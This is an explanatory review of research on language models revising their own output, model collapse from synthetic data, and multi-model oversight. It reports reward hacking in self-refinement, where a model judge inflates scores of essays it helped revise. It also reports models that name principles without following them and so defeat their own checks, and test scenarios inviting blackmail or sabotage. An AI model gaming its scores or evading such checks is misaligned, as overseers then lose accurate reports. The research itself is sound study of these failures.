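Newer models can correct some of their own mistakes without help. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a second attempt at several kinds of task. The clearest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must assign true or false to each statement so that a list of conditions holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent without changing any correct answer to a wrong one, and the other four models improved too.

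On other tasks, new errors offset many of the corrections. In a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75 percent of its answers and changed 13.25 percent from right to wrong. It also did worse after revising its clues in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Codenames has no single correct clue, and the model replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns.

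Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, chose problems where it is less obvious what a good answer needs. They gave 34 models five attempts at 1,000 problems in law, maths, the humanities and other fields. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged about ten items. From the first attempt to the fifth, the models' pass rates changed by −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, rose from 18.7 to 20.8 percent.

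Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 percent when the researchers told it after each attempt which checklist items it had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 percent with the checklist but no feedback on its answers, compared with 31.3 percent without the checklist. The models could therefore make many of the necessary changes but failed to identify them on their own. However, the researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items may have given away part of the solution.

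### Corrections and new errors

A small change in accuracy can hide a lot of revision in both directions. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two with a simple formula:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × recovery rate) − (share right × harm rate)

The recovery rate is the proportion of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the proportion of right answers that it makes wrong. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B had a recovery rate of 35.0 percent and a harm rate of 5.4 percent. Because 89.3 percent of its first answers were right, revision still made more answers wrong (159) than it corrected (122). With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 60 percent, revision would have raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points.

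Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when accuracy equals recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate), which is 86.5 percent here. If the rates stayed constant, repeated revision would move accuracy toward that level from above or below, by the same mathematics as the chain that switches between "begin" and "start". In practice the rates probably change, because revision fixes the easiest mistakes first.

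Zhang tested 29 open models on three sets of questions, covering 82 combinations of model and question set. A second round lowered accuracy in 39 of them. It also produced some large gains, such as a rise from 17.4 to 43.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, although revision still made 19.1 percent of that model's correct answers wrong.

### People and models revise the same answers

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people under the same conditions. Each participant first answered a question alone. In a second pass, participants saw the question again with an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, and could keep or change it. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise, usually four or five per question.

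One task was to read a film review and predict the score from 1 to 10 that its writer gave. Another was to choose which of four explanations would lead to a given answer to a maths question. The table gives the average squared error for the film ratings, where lower is better, and the accuracy for the maths questions.

| | Film error, first pass | Film error, second pass | Change | Maths, first pass | Maths, second pass |
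|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 | 1.855 | 5.1% worse | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 | 2.242 | 11.5% worse | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 | 2.058 | 29.2% worse | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 | 2.021 | 14.8% worse | 80.1% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 | 1.937 | 8.4% worse | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| People, average | 2.431 | 1.997 | 17.8% better | 83.0% | 88.0% |

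Tao and colleagues convert these results into "information gain", measured in bits. For maths, they divide the probability of a right answer after revision by the probability before, then take the base-2 logarithm. A model that was right in five runs out of ten before revision and eight after would gain log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.68 bits. The five models' actual gains were all close to zero. For film ratings, they divide the first error by the second and take half the logarithm of the result, which gives −0.18 bits for Claude and +0.14 for people.

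The conversion puts both tasks on one scale, but it only restates accuracy and error, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. It is more useful to compare revising an answer with answering again without seeing the first attempt. Over ten runs on the maths questions, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when it revised. On a third task, about the order of events, the paper's text reports no significant gain for any model, but its table shows a significant rise for Claude, from 53.0 to 54.8 percent.

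The prompt caused part of the loss on film ratings. It described the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the models' own, and asked them to agree or disagree. When a neutral prompt asked for a change only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

People started with larger errors than any of the models, which left them more room to improve, and after revising they were only about as accurate as the models. The three best annotators offer a fairer comparison, since they started out as accurate as Claude and still cut their error by 24.8 percent. However, some of the second-pass answers were revisions of another person's work, so a second opinion may have contributed to the human gains.

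In another test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised maths answers up to five times. Almost all of any gain came from the first revision, whether a model revised its own answer, worked from two of its own attempts or revised the other model's answer. Only the weaker model benefited from the other model's answers, and it did so only once.

All five main models date from 2024 or January 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones. Tao and colleagues also repeated the maths test with two later models, and both scored slightly lower after revising. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent and GPT-5.2 from 84.2 to 83.1 percent.

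### Does revision need new information?

Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer without an external signal. The model produced its first answer from the question and some random choices, so rereading that answer adds no evidence about the truth beyond what was already in the question and the model. The data-processing inequality implies the same for a chain of revisions.

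The argument is sound about information, but a model may also fail because it has not done enough computation. The question "What is 17 × 24?" determines its answer, 408, so someone who gets it wrong can correct it by multiplying again, without any new facts. But a model that never learned a minor poet's birthday cannot work it out by rereading its guess. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, also concludes that internal feedback cannot supply missing knowledge.

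The human results also count against a strict version of the argument. People who revised their own answers received no outside information either, so an argument that ruled out improvement for models would rule it out for people too.

Extra computation can get more out of a model's existing knowledge. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each maths problem several times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7 percent with one answer to 82.5 with three and 88.2 with nine. When three copies of the model debated their answers, also using nine responses in total, accuracy was 83.0 percent. For that model, independent attempts used the computation better than criticism did.

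Newer models might benefit more from criticism, but the logic puzzles do not settle this, because Stav and colleagues did not compare criticism with other uses of the same computation. Other evidence suggests that models can notice errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues planted mistakes in models' reasoning, and the models often corrected them as they continued. Developers can also train a model to correct itself and then use it without outside feedback, according to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026).

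Even a very small external signal changes the result. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues told each model only whether its maths answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o reached 86.5 percent, compared with 79.1 percent when it revised unaided. Much of the benefit came from keeping right answers, which the models did at least 97 percent of the time. Mistral Large and Llama corrected only about 17 percent of the answers they were told were wrong, half the rate expected from guessing among the other three options. A model may therefore need to be told what is wrong with an answer as well as that it is wrong.

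### When the model's own score guides the rounds

When the same model writes and scores a text, its scores may share the errors in its writing. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 personal essays for college applications. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Human readers then scored the versions with the same marking guide, and no one read more than one version of the same essay.

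With GPT-3.5, the scores given by the model rose, while those given by human readers levelled off and then fell in the last round. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system improves its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Both sets of scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one round or later declined.

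How much the judge inflated its scores depended on what it had seen. A copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without the revision history gave marks close to the human ones. The inflation was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was worse with three rounds of shared history than with one. When one saw more history than the other, the gap between model and human scores was not statistically significant.

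GPT-4 showed a milder version of this effect, and the human scores for its later essays rose. The experiment used few essays and two models that are now old, but it gives a reason to distrust a rising score that no one outside the revision loop has checked.

### Repeated revision of code

Revision can also make code worse in ways the prompt does not mention. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, began with ten pieces of code that had passed a security review. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times with each of four kinds of prompt, which asked for speed, new features, better security or general improvement. The average number of security flaws rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

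In one chain, the prompts asked for faster code that did the same job. The first revision removed the checks that stop a program from writing outside its allotted memory. By the seventh, the model had built its own system for managing memory, with several serious flaws. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws in total, and requests for better security led to 38. Some of the increase in flaws probably came from the code getting longer and more complicated, since more complex versions tended to have more flaws. The experiment had no human programmers for comparison.

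*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43.7 percent of 96 GPT-4o revision chains had more flaws after ten rounds than at the start. Explicitly prompting for security reduced the figure to 28.6 percent.

They then added a standard scanner that rejected any revision with new flaws, but the share of chains with hidden losses of security rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent. The scanner missed these losses because it looks for known patterns of dangerous code and cannot detect the deletion of a safety check. This does not explain why the losses became more common. The share fell to 2.1 percent with a fuller system that combined the scanner with tests, a limit on the size of each change and a list of protections that no revision could remove.

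### Tests, proof checkers and faulty checkers

A reliable test prevents a bad round from doing lasting damage, because the revising program can reject the new version. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, had three models revise code for ten rounds to make it faster and use less memory. After each round, they tested the code and kept the new version only if it scored higher than the best one so far, so the retained score could never fall. All three models improved the code, mostly in the first three or four rounds.

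Formal verifiers, including proof checkers, give a stricter signal. In the classical method that Chen and colleagues adapted, a program proposes a solution and a verifier tests it against an exact specification. If the solution fails, the verifier supplies a counterexample, a case where it goes wrong, and the next proposal must handle that case. Each failure permanently rules out some wrong solutions. But the guarantee covers only what the specification includes. A program can meet its specification and still be insecure if nobody specified the security requirement. Most ordinary prose has no exact specification.

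Many practical checkers are unreliable. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, warn that the share of answers a checker accepts can rise while the share that are right falls. Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, it accepts 60 percent overall. Suppose that after revision only 40 percent are right, but the wrong answers have become more convincing and the checker accepts 60 percent of them. It now accepts 72 percent of all answers.

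The paper suggests that a weak checker is enough to cause this. But by its own formula, a better-than-chance checker with constant error rates would accept fewer answers as quality fell. The danger arises when revision changes the kind of mistakes the checker has to detect, as apparently happened with the essays.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to run a fixed number of rounds. It needs no measurement, but it gives a text that was finished after one round as many rounds as a text that still has serious faults. Stopping when the edits become small, as Wu and colleagues suggest for polished abstracts, requires only a comparison of two versions, but a stable text can still contain mistakes.

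A model can also decide for itself when to stop revising. In *TUMIX* (2025), several agents answered the same question and saw one another's answers between rounds. Asking a model whether to stop, after a minimum of two rounds, worked better than waiting for the majority answer to settle or using confidence scores. But a model that cannot find its own faults may stop too soon. In *RefineBench*, models typically stopped around the third or fourth attempt, when most of their answers still failed. Lee and colleagues found that models that went on longer tended to score lower.

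If a reliable score is available, the decision becomes a comparison of value and cost. Hammar and colleagues show that another round is worthwhile only if

value of a perfect score × expected rise in score > cost of the round

In the experiment, a round cost about 1 cent with Claude Haiku 4.5, half a cent with GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and a quarter of a cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If a perfect score of 1 is worth a dollar, a round with Haiku is worth running only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.01. Because the expected rise shrinks as the score improves and the program always keeps its best version, once a round is not worth its cost, no later round will be. A single threshold is therefore enough for the whole process.

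This rule gave a better balance of quality and cost than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models. The saving per task is small, but for a million tasks with Haiku, ten rounds would cost about $100,000 and four rounds about $40,000. These figures exclude the work of writing the tests, which may cost more than running the model.

When the checker makes mistakes, the rule must also account for the harm from revision. Wu, Shen and colleagues revise an answer only while the estimated probability that it is right is below the break-even point, recovery ÷ (recovery + harm). With Llama-3.1-70B's rates on the reading questions, revision would stop once an answer was at least 86.5 percent likely to be right. In a stress test on school maths, designed to make revision harmful, accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher with this rule than with five compulsory rounds. The rule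 used an average of 0.72 rounds, and much of its advantage came from not revising.

The rule requires several checks of each answer and up to 300 labelled examples of answers before and after revision, to estimate how often the reviser helps and harms. Those estimates may no longer hold if the model or task changes. If they are too uncertain, the fallback is to keep the current version unless the new one does clearly better in the checks.

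Zhang tried to avoid unnecessary rounds by predicting from the first answer whether a revision would help. On the reading questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8 to 86.0 percent, whereas revising every answer lowered it to 72.3. On a test of causal reasoning, the same approach left Qwen3-Coder at 56.1 percent, whereas revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The second result shows that the corrections a stopping rule misses can outweigh the computation it saves.

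## How does this differ from model collapse in training?

A revision chain changes only the text, while model collapse makes the models worse, because each new one learns from text that earlier ones produced. If a chain ruins a report, the report's owner can start again from the original with the same undamaged model. A collapsed model has lost part of what it could write, so the damage affects all its output.

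The two processes can overlap, because developers now deliberately train models on web text that another model has rephrased. The rephrased text often helps when developers mix it with original text. It is less clear whether the new models also learn the narrower style that rewriting produces.

### How a model forgets a rare word

The simplest language model is a list of words with a probability for each. Training it means counting how often each word occurs in a sample of, say, 1,000 words. It writes by drawing words at random with those probabilities. The next model trains on 1,000 words written by the first.

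Suppose "perchance" has a probability of one in 1,000. The chance that a sample of 1,000 words omits it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. The next model, trained on that sample, then gives the word a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it. The sample might instead contain "perchance" twice, which would double its probability, but later samples can reverse that increase.

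*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) shows that this process eventually leaves only one word. Each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share of the text. Each generation of training estimates the probabilities again, so a word's share drifts until it reaches zero or 100 percent and then stays there. By contrast, the chains that switched between "begin" and "start" used a revision operator with fixed probabilities, so the share of "begin" levelled off at 25 percent.

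Rare words usually disappear first. Under a formula in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), a word that occurs once in a large original sample has about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten generations. The chance rises to about 82 percent for a word that occurs ten times and almost 100 percent for one that occurs a hundred times.

Real models add two other kinds of error. A model may be too simple to represent the data, or its training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues expect these errors to add to the sampling loss in most cases, though they can offset it.

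### Refitting a normal distribution

The same loss affects quantities such as sentence length. Suppose a model represents sentence length by a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each generation draws 100 values from the current curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. That mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the distances are slightly smaller than they would be from the true mean. With n values, the estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which gives

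expected variance after k generations = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With 100 values and 100 generations, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent of the original variance.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays at its original level. But Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in any single run still collapses to zero with probability one. This happens because the random errors multiply. For example, a variance that rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent ends at 99 percent of its starting value.

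With samples of 100, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its original variance after 100 generations, even with the unbiased estimate. About a quarter of runs end with more variance than they started with, which keeps the average across runs at 100 percent. With the maximum likelihood estimate, the median falls to about 13 percent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by single runs, because a developer trains only one sequence of models.

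Larger samples slow the process roughly in proportion. With 100 values per generation, the bound from Suresh and colleagues guarantees at least a 90 percent chance that the standard deviation is below a tenth of its original value after about 1,840 generations. With 1,000 values, the same guarantee requires about 18,400 generations.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had it read each 64-token passage and predict the next 64 tokens. They trained the next model on these predictions, which formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

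They measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random 10 percent of the original data, it rose only slightly. But those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

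The ninth model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some that it would never have generated. Common patterns became more common while new errors accumulated. Penalizing repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

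The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss faster because it keeps the few most probable continuations at each step and so favours common wording. The main setting was also artificial, which *Nature*'s readers could easily overlook. Nobody has to throw away all human text before training a new model.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. In one condition the new stories replaced the old ones as training data, and in the other they were added to all the earlier stories, including the originals.

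With replacement, the error on test stories rose with each generation. By the tenth, the smallest model was writing sentences such as "It was other." The error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1, which fits the suspicion that favouring likely words speeds up collapse. With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell for every model size and both temperatures tested.

Accumulation also gives later models more data. To test whether the extra volume alone prevented the decline, the team let the replacement dataset grow at the same rate but filled it only with new synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

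GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The results therefore show the value of keeping the first dataset, whoever wrote it, but provide little evidence about what human writing adds.

A simple mathematical case explains the difference. Suppose each model fits a linear equation to noisy data and then produces new noisy data from its own equation. If E₁ is the first model's expected error, the error after n generations is:

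- with replacement, E₁ × n
- with accumulation, E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if new data replace the old, and 1.63 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the data from generation i make up 1/i of the pool when they arrive, so their noise shifts the equation by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

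A plain revision chain resembles replacement, since each step receives only the latest version.

Accumulation did not work perfectly in a test with pictures of faces, where the error still rose slowly and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. Rarer features can therefore disappear even when the average error is modest.

### The case for "strong" collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a different problem. They mixed real and synthetic data in fixed proportions, then increased the total. Normally, more data should keep reducing the error. For a simple linear model with plenty of data, they found instead that

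error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of values the model must learn, n is the number of training examples, p is the share of them that is synthetic, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off above zero for any fixed synthetic share.

The paper's first version gives a share of 1 percent as an example, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with 0.1 percent. Neither figure is a threshold, because the formula has none. But the limit may be very low. If σ² and c² are both 1 and 1 percent of the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001. The first term stays larger until there are 10,000 examples for each value the model must learn. With 10 percent synthetic data, the two terms are equal at 100 examples per value.

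Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem, because in this setting the best weight for them approaches zero as the amount of data grows. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that the problem was often worse in larger models, although the theory predicts that this can reverse when a model is very large relative to its data.

Dohmatob and colleagues' language test used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and children's stories written by another model. Adding synthetic stories made performance improve more slowly as the amount of data grew. They expect the improvement to plateau eventually, but the evidence for a plateau is much stronger in the linear theory than in language models.

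The two papers' results are compatible. One team asked whether the error grows without limit over many generations, and the other asked whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. If the error settles at a value above zero, the answer to both questions is no.

### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which the table paraphrases.

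| Definition | When a model has collapsed |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic error | Its error on real data rises rapidly and severely |
| Any added error | It does at all worse than a model trained only on real data |
| Unbounded error | The error grows without limit over the generations |
| Vanishing variance | Its outputs become nearly identical |
| Changed scaling | More data no longer helps as much as it would with real data |
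| Lost or merged modes | Whole categories of data disappear or blend together |
| Lost tails | Rare cases disappear |
| Invented data | It produces things that real data would not contain |

Whether a result counts as model collapse can depend on the definition used. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

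A single paper can also use more than one definition. Shumailov and colleagues describe collapse as the loss of rare cases, followed by a distribution that barely resembles the original. But in their theorem about normal distributions, they also prove that the expected distance from the original grows without limit. That growth comes from the mean, which shifts by a small random amount in each generation. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, shrinking variance does not cause it. With 100 values per generation and an unbiased estimate of the variance, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point equals the original variance after 100 generations and twice that after 200.

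Even this result describes an average over many runs. Suresh and colleagues prove that in any single run, the variance eventually becomes so small that the mean stops moving. The average grows without limit because of increasingly rare runs with a very large variance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse, where a model can write only one word, would take under replacement. In the word-list model, the expected number of generations is proportional to the number of words in each sample multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. With the amount of text available today, that would be trillions of generations. Total collapse is therefore not a practical concern, but rare words can disappear from the same model within a few generations.

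They make a similar distinction in their own forecast. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error as long as real data remain in the pool, but they do expect some rare data to disappear and cannot tell how much. Two of the four, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the two papers are not independent support for accumulation.

### The dispute in 2026

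Fresh human data, which the earlier accumulation experiments did not add, has a larger role in newer theory. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a normal distribution where each new batch mixes real values with values from the current model, without labels showing which are which. The next model trains on all the data so far.

The model provably converges to the true distribution if every batch contains any fixed share of real data, however small. The share can even shrink toward zero if it shrinks slowly enough. For batches of equal size, a share of 1/ln(t + 2) in generation t is enough, but 1/√t is not. If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

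This is compatible with strong collapse because the two theories make different assumptions about the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a source with a fixed error, so c² stays the same however much data the model receives. In the newer theory, fresh real data keep correcting the model that generates the synthetic data, so its errors shrink too.

Recovery can be extremely slow, however. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the expected squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. It takes 32 times as much when 90 percent is synthetic and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99 percent is. In one simulation with 90 percent synthetic data, the error rose by 25 percent before falling. Identifying and removing synthetic data would therefore help most when most of the data is synthetic.

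Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on small pictures. When the training data included any share of new real pictures, every later generation was better than the first, but when the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped. The theory does not predict this plateau, and they suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

Other recent papers reach less optimistic conclusions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares of real data do not prevent collapse, and that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

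The definition of model collapse is also unsettled. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model trained on 99 percent synthetic data could count as collapsed throughout training, even if it is slowly converging to the truth.

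### When rephrased text helps

Developers rephrase web pages because good original text is limited and much of the web is badly written. One project, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens. Developers revise the text once and then train a new model on the results.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. For the synthetic training data, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model either rewrote web pages or wrote new "textbooks" on topics taken from them. The researchers measured how well the trained models predicted existing text from Wikipedia and 14 other sources.

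Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on the original web text. But a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse than those trained on web text. Models trained on one-third textbooks overtook the web-text models after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

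Rephrasing may have been safer because a rephraser can copy facts and unusual words from the source document, while a textbook writer has to supply most of the content itself. Similarly, in the telephone-game experiments, rephrasing pulled texts toward an attractor less strongly than more open tasks did.

Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed. Rephrased text caused no degradation at the scales they consider foreseeable, but the textbook mixtures showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. They expect larger models to tolerate less synthetic text, though they base this partly on extrapolating far beyond the models they trained. Their experiments cover only one generation, so they cannot show whether harm would accumulate over more generations.

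The kind of rewriting matters too. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, to rewrite high-quality web pages in different formats. For each format, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of the rewritten pages and the originals. The table gives average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and maths.

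| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.82 |
| Original pages plus extracted knowledge | 11.81 |
| Original pages plus summaries | 13.01 |
| Original pages plus Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| DCLM, the best original web collection tested | 13.77 |
| Original pages plus questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Original pages plus tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Original pages plus maths problems | 15.31 |

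Plain paraphrases worked better as training data than their source text, but not as well as the best original collection. Text rewritten as questions, tables or worked problems did better than both. Many of the tests also consist of questions, and some involve tables or school maths, so part of the advantage may come from practice with similar formats. Using a larger model for the rewriting did not consistently help. With the maths format, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 14.76, below the 1-billion version.

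Paraphrases can also replace exact repetition. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), models improved until they had seen the same text about 20 times, then got sharply worse as they overfitted to its exact wording. With paraphrases, they kept improving until about 40 exposures. This worked only for models with at least 7 billion parameters, and paraphrases slightly harmed a 1-billion-parameter model. When the models processed 256 examples at a time, the benefit nearly disappeared, and paraphrasing became a disadvantage for learning facts.

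Rephrasing therefore adds variety when a model would otherwise train on the same document 40 times, but replacing documents by 40 writers with one paraphrase of each is likely to remove some of their variety.

### Does narrowing reach the next model?

Revision by language models usually makes different writers' styles more alike, so rephrased training data probably varies less in style than its sources. The next model does not necessarily write more uniformly, because developers usually mix in original text and a model can learn several styles from the same dataset.

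The variance of a dataset can understate how much unusual writing is lost when part of it is rephrased. Suppose rephrasing reduces the variance of some feature of style by 40 percent without moving its average, and half the training text is rephrased. The variance of the dataset falls by only 20 percent. But if the feature follows a bell curve, the share of texts more than two original standard deviations from the average falls from 4.6 to 2.8 percent, a reduction of almost 40 percent. If rephrasing also moves the average, the mixture may even have a higher variance than the original text, because it contains two styles.

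Kang and colleagues found that their models did worse when words common in the test texts were rare or absent in the training data. Original web text had the widest vocabulary, and its word frequencies were closest to those of the tests, yet it did not produce the best models. So losing words hurts a model, but other benefits of rephrased text can outweigh the harm.

Average prediction error and test scores do not show whether a model's own writing has become more uniform, and they could also miss a change in certainty. If a rephraser changes "may cause" to "causes" in thousands of medical articles, a model trained on them might learn the firmer claim and still answer most test questions correctly. The evidence on rephrased text does not establish how often this happens.

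Whether such losses accumulate depends on what developers rephrase next. If each new model rephrases the same human documents, earlier models' changes to those pages do not carry over, though the new model may have learned a narrower style in training. If each new model rephrases an earlier model's output, the text goes through a chain of revisions, each by a different model.

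## What does this mean for oversight that passes text through several models?

Passing text through several models can weaken oversight, because any rewrite may remove a warning or strengthen a claim before the final judge reads it. It can also improve oversight if the models check the text against the original or outside evidence, so it matters a lot whether each model receives the original or only the previous version.

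Oversight here means checking what an AI system has written or done so that a person can correct or stop it. Companies give part of this work to models because there is far more text than people can read.

### Critique and revision

In an influential early design, a model rewrites its own harmful answers. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, took a model trained to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and next to rewrite the answer without that content. In the revision, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and mentioned the legal risk. The next round started with the same request and the revised answer, and used a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

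The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later improvements were harder to see. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored the answers higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness after every revision. Part of the drop in helpfulness is intended, since a good answer should not help the hacker. Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end, so the later gains in harmlessness may be smaller than they look.

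The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised without one. A critique is therefore weak evidence of what was wrong with an answer, even when the revision improves the answer.

Bai and colleagues used the revised answers to train a new model, and Anthropic's current method grew out of this approach. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Its model Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

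In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how much one such rewrite can help. Claude wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, then reviewed each one alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. After training on the rewritten answers, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1 percent of test scenarios that gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage or similar acts. When it was trained on the answers from before the rewrite, the rate was 19 percent, compared with 22 percent before any of this training. The reviewing model could read the whole conversation and the written standard, so it did not have to rely on a summary.

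Other systems revise as they answer. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model rates its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises it only if a rating falls below 3. With GPT-4.1 mini, the violation rate fell from 7.7 to 3.5 percent on one set of prompts and from 10.4 to 2.0 percent on another. A larger model judged the violations and agreed with human raters 81 to 89 percent of the time.

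Bell and colleagues also tried a more thorough method with separate critiques. On their demanding principles, it reduced violations to 1.8 percent after one cycle and 1.4 percent after several, but running several cycles used almost six times as many tokens as *Reflect*. On three principles that the model already followed well, one cycle raised the violation rate from 0.27 to 0.60 percent. If each of 500 answers received three ratings, violations rose from four to nine, which could be due to chance.

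Training on revised answers may also make a model harder to check. When Bell and colleagues trained a model this way and then used it inside *Reflect*, the results could be worse than with an ordinary model. They suggest the model had learned to name the principles without fully following them, so its self-check found nothing to correct.

The choice of principles matters too. *Statutory AI* (2026) had models revise harmful answers against legal norms and compared this with the original method. According to two model judges, the share of harmful answers fell by at least 52 percentage points with the legal norms and at least 42 with the original method.

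### Summaries of summaries

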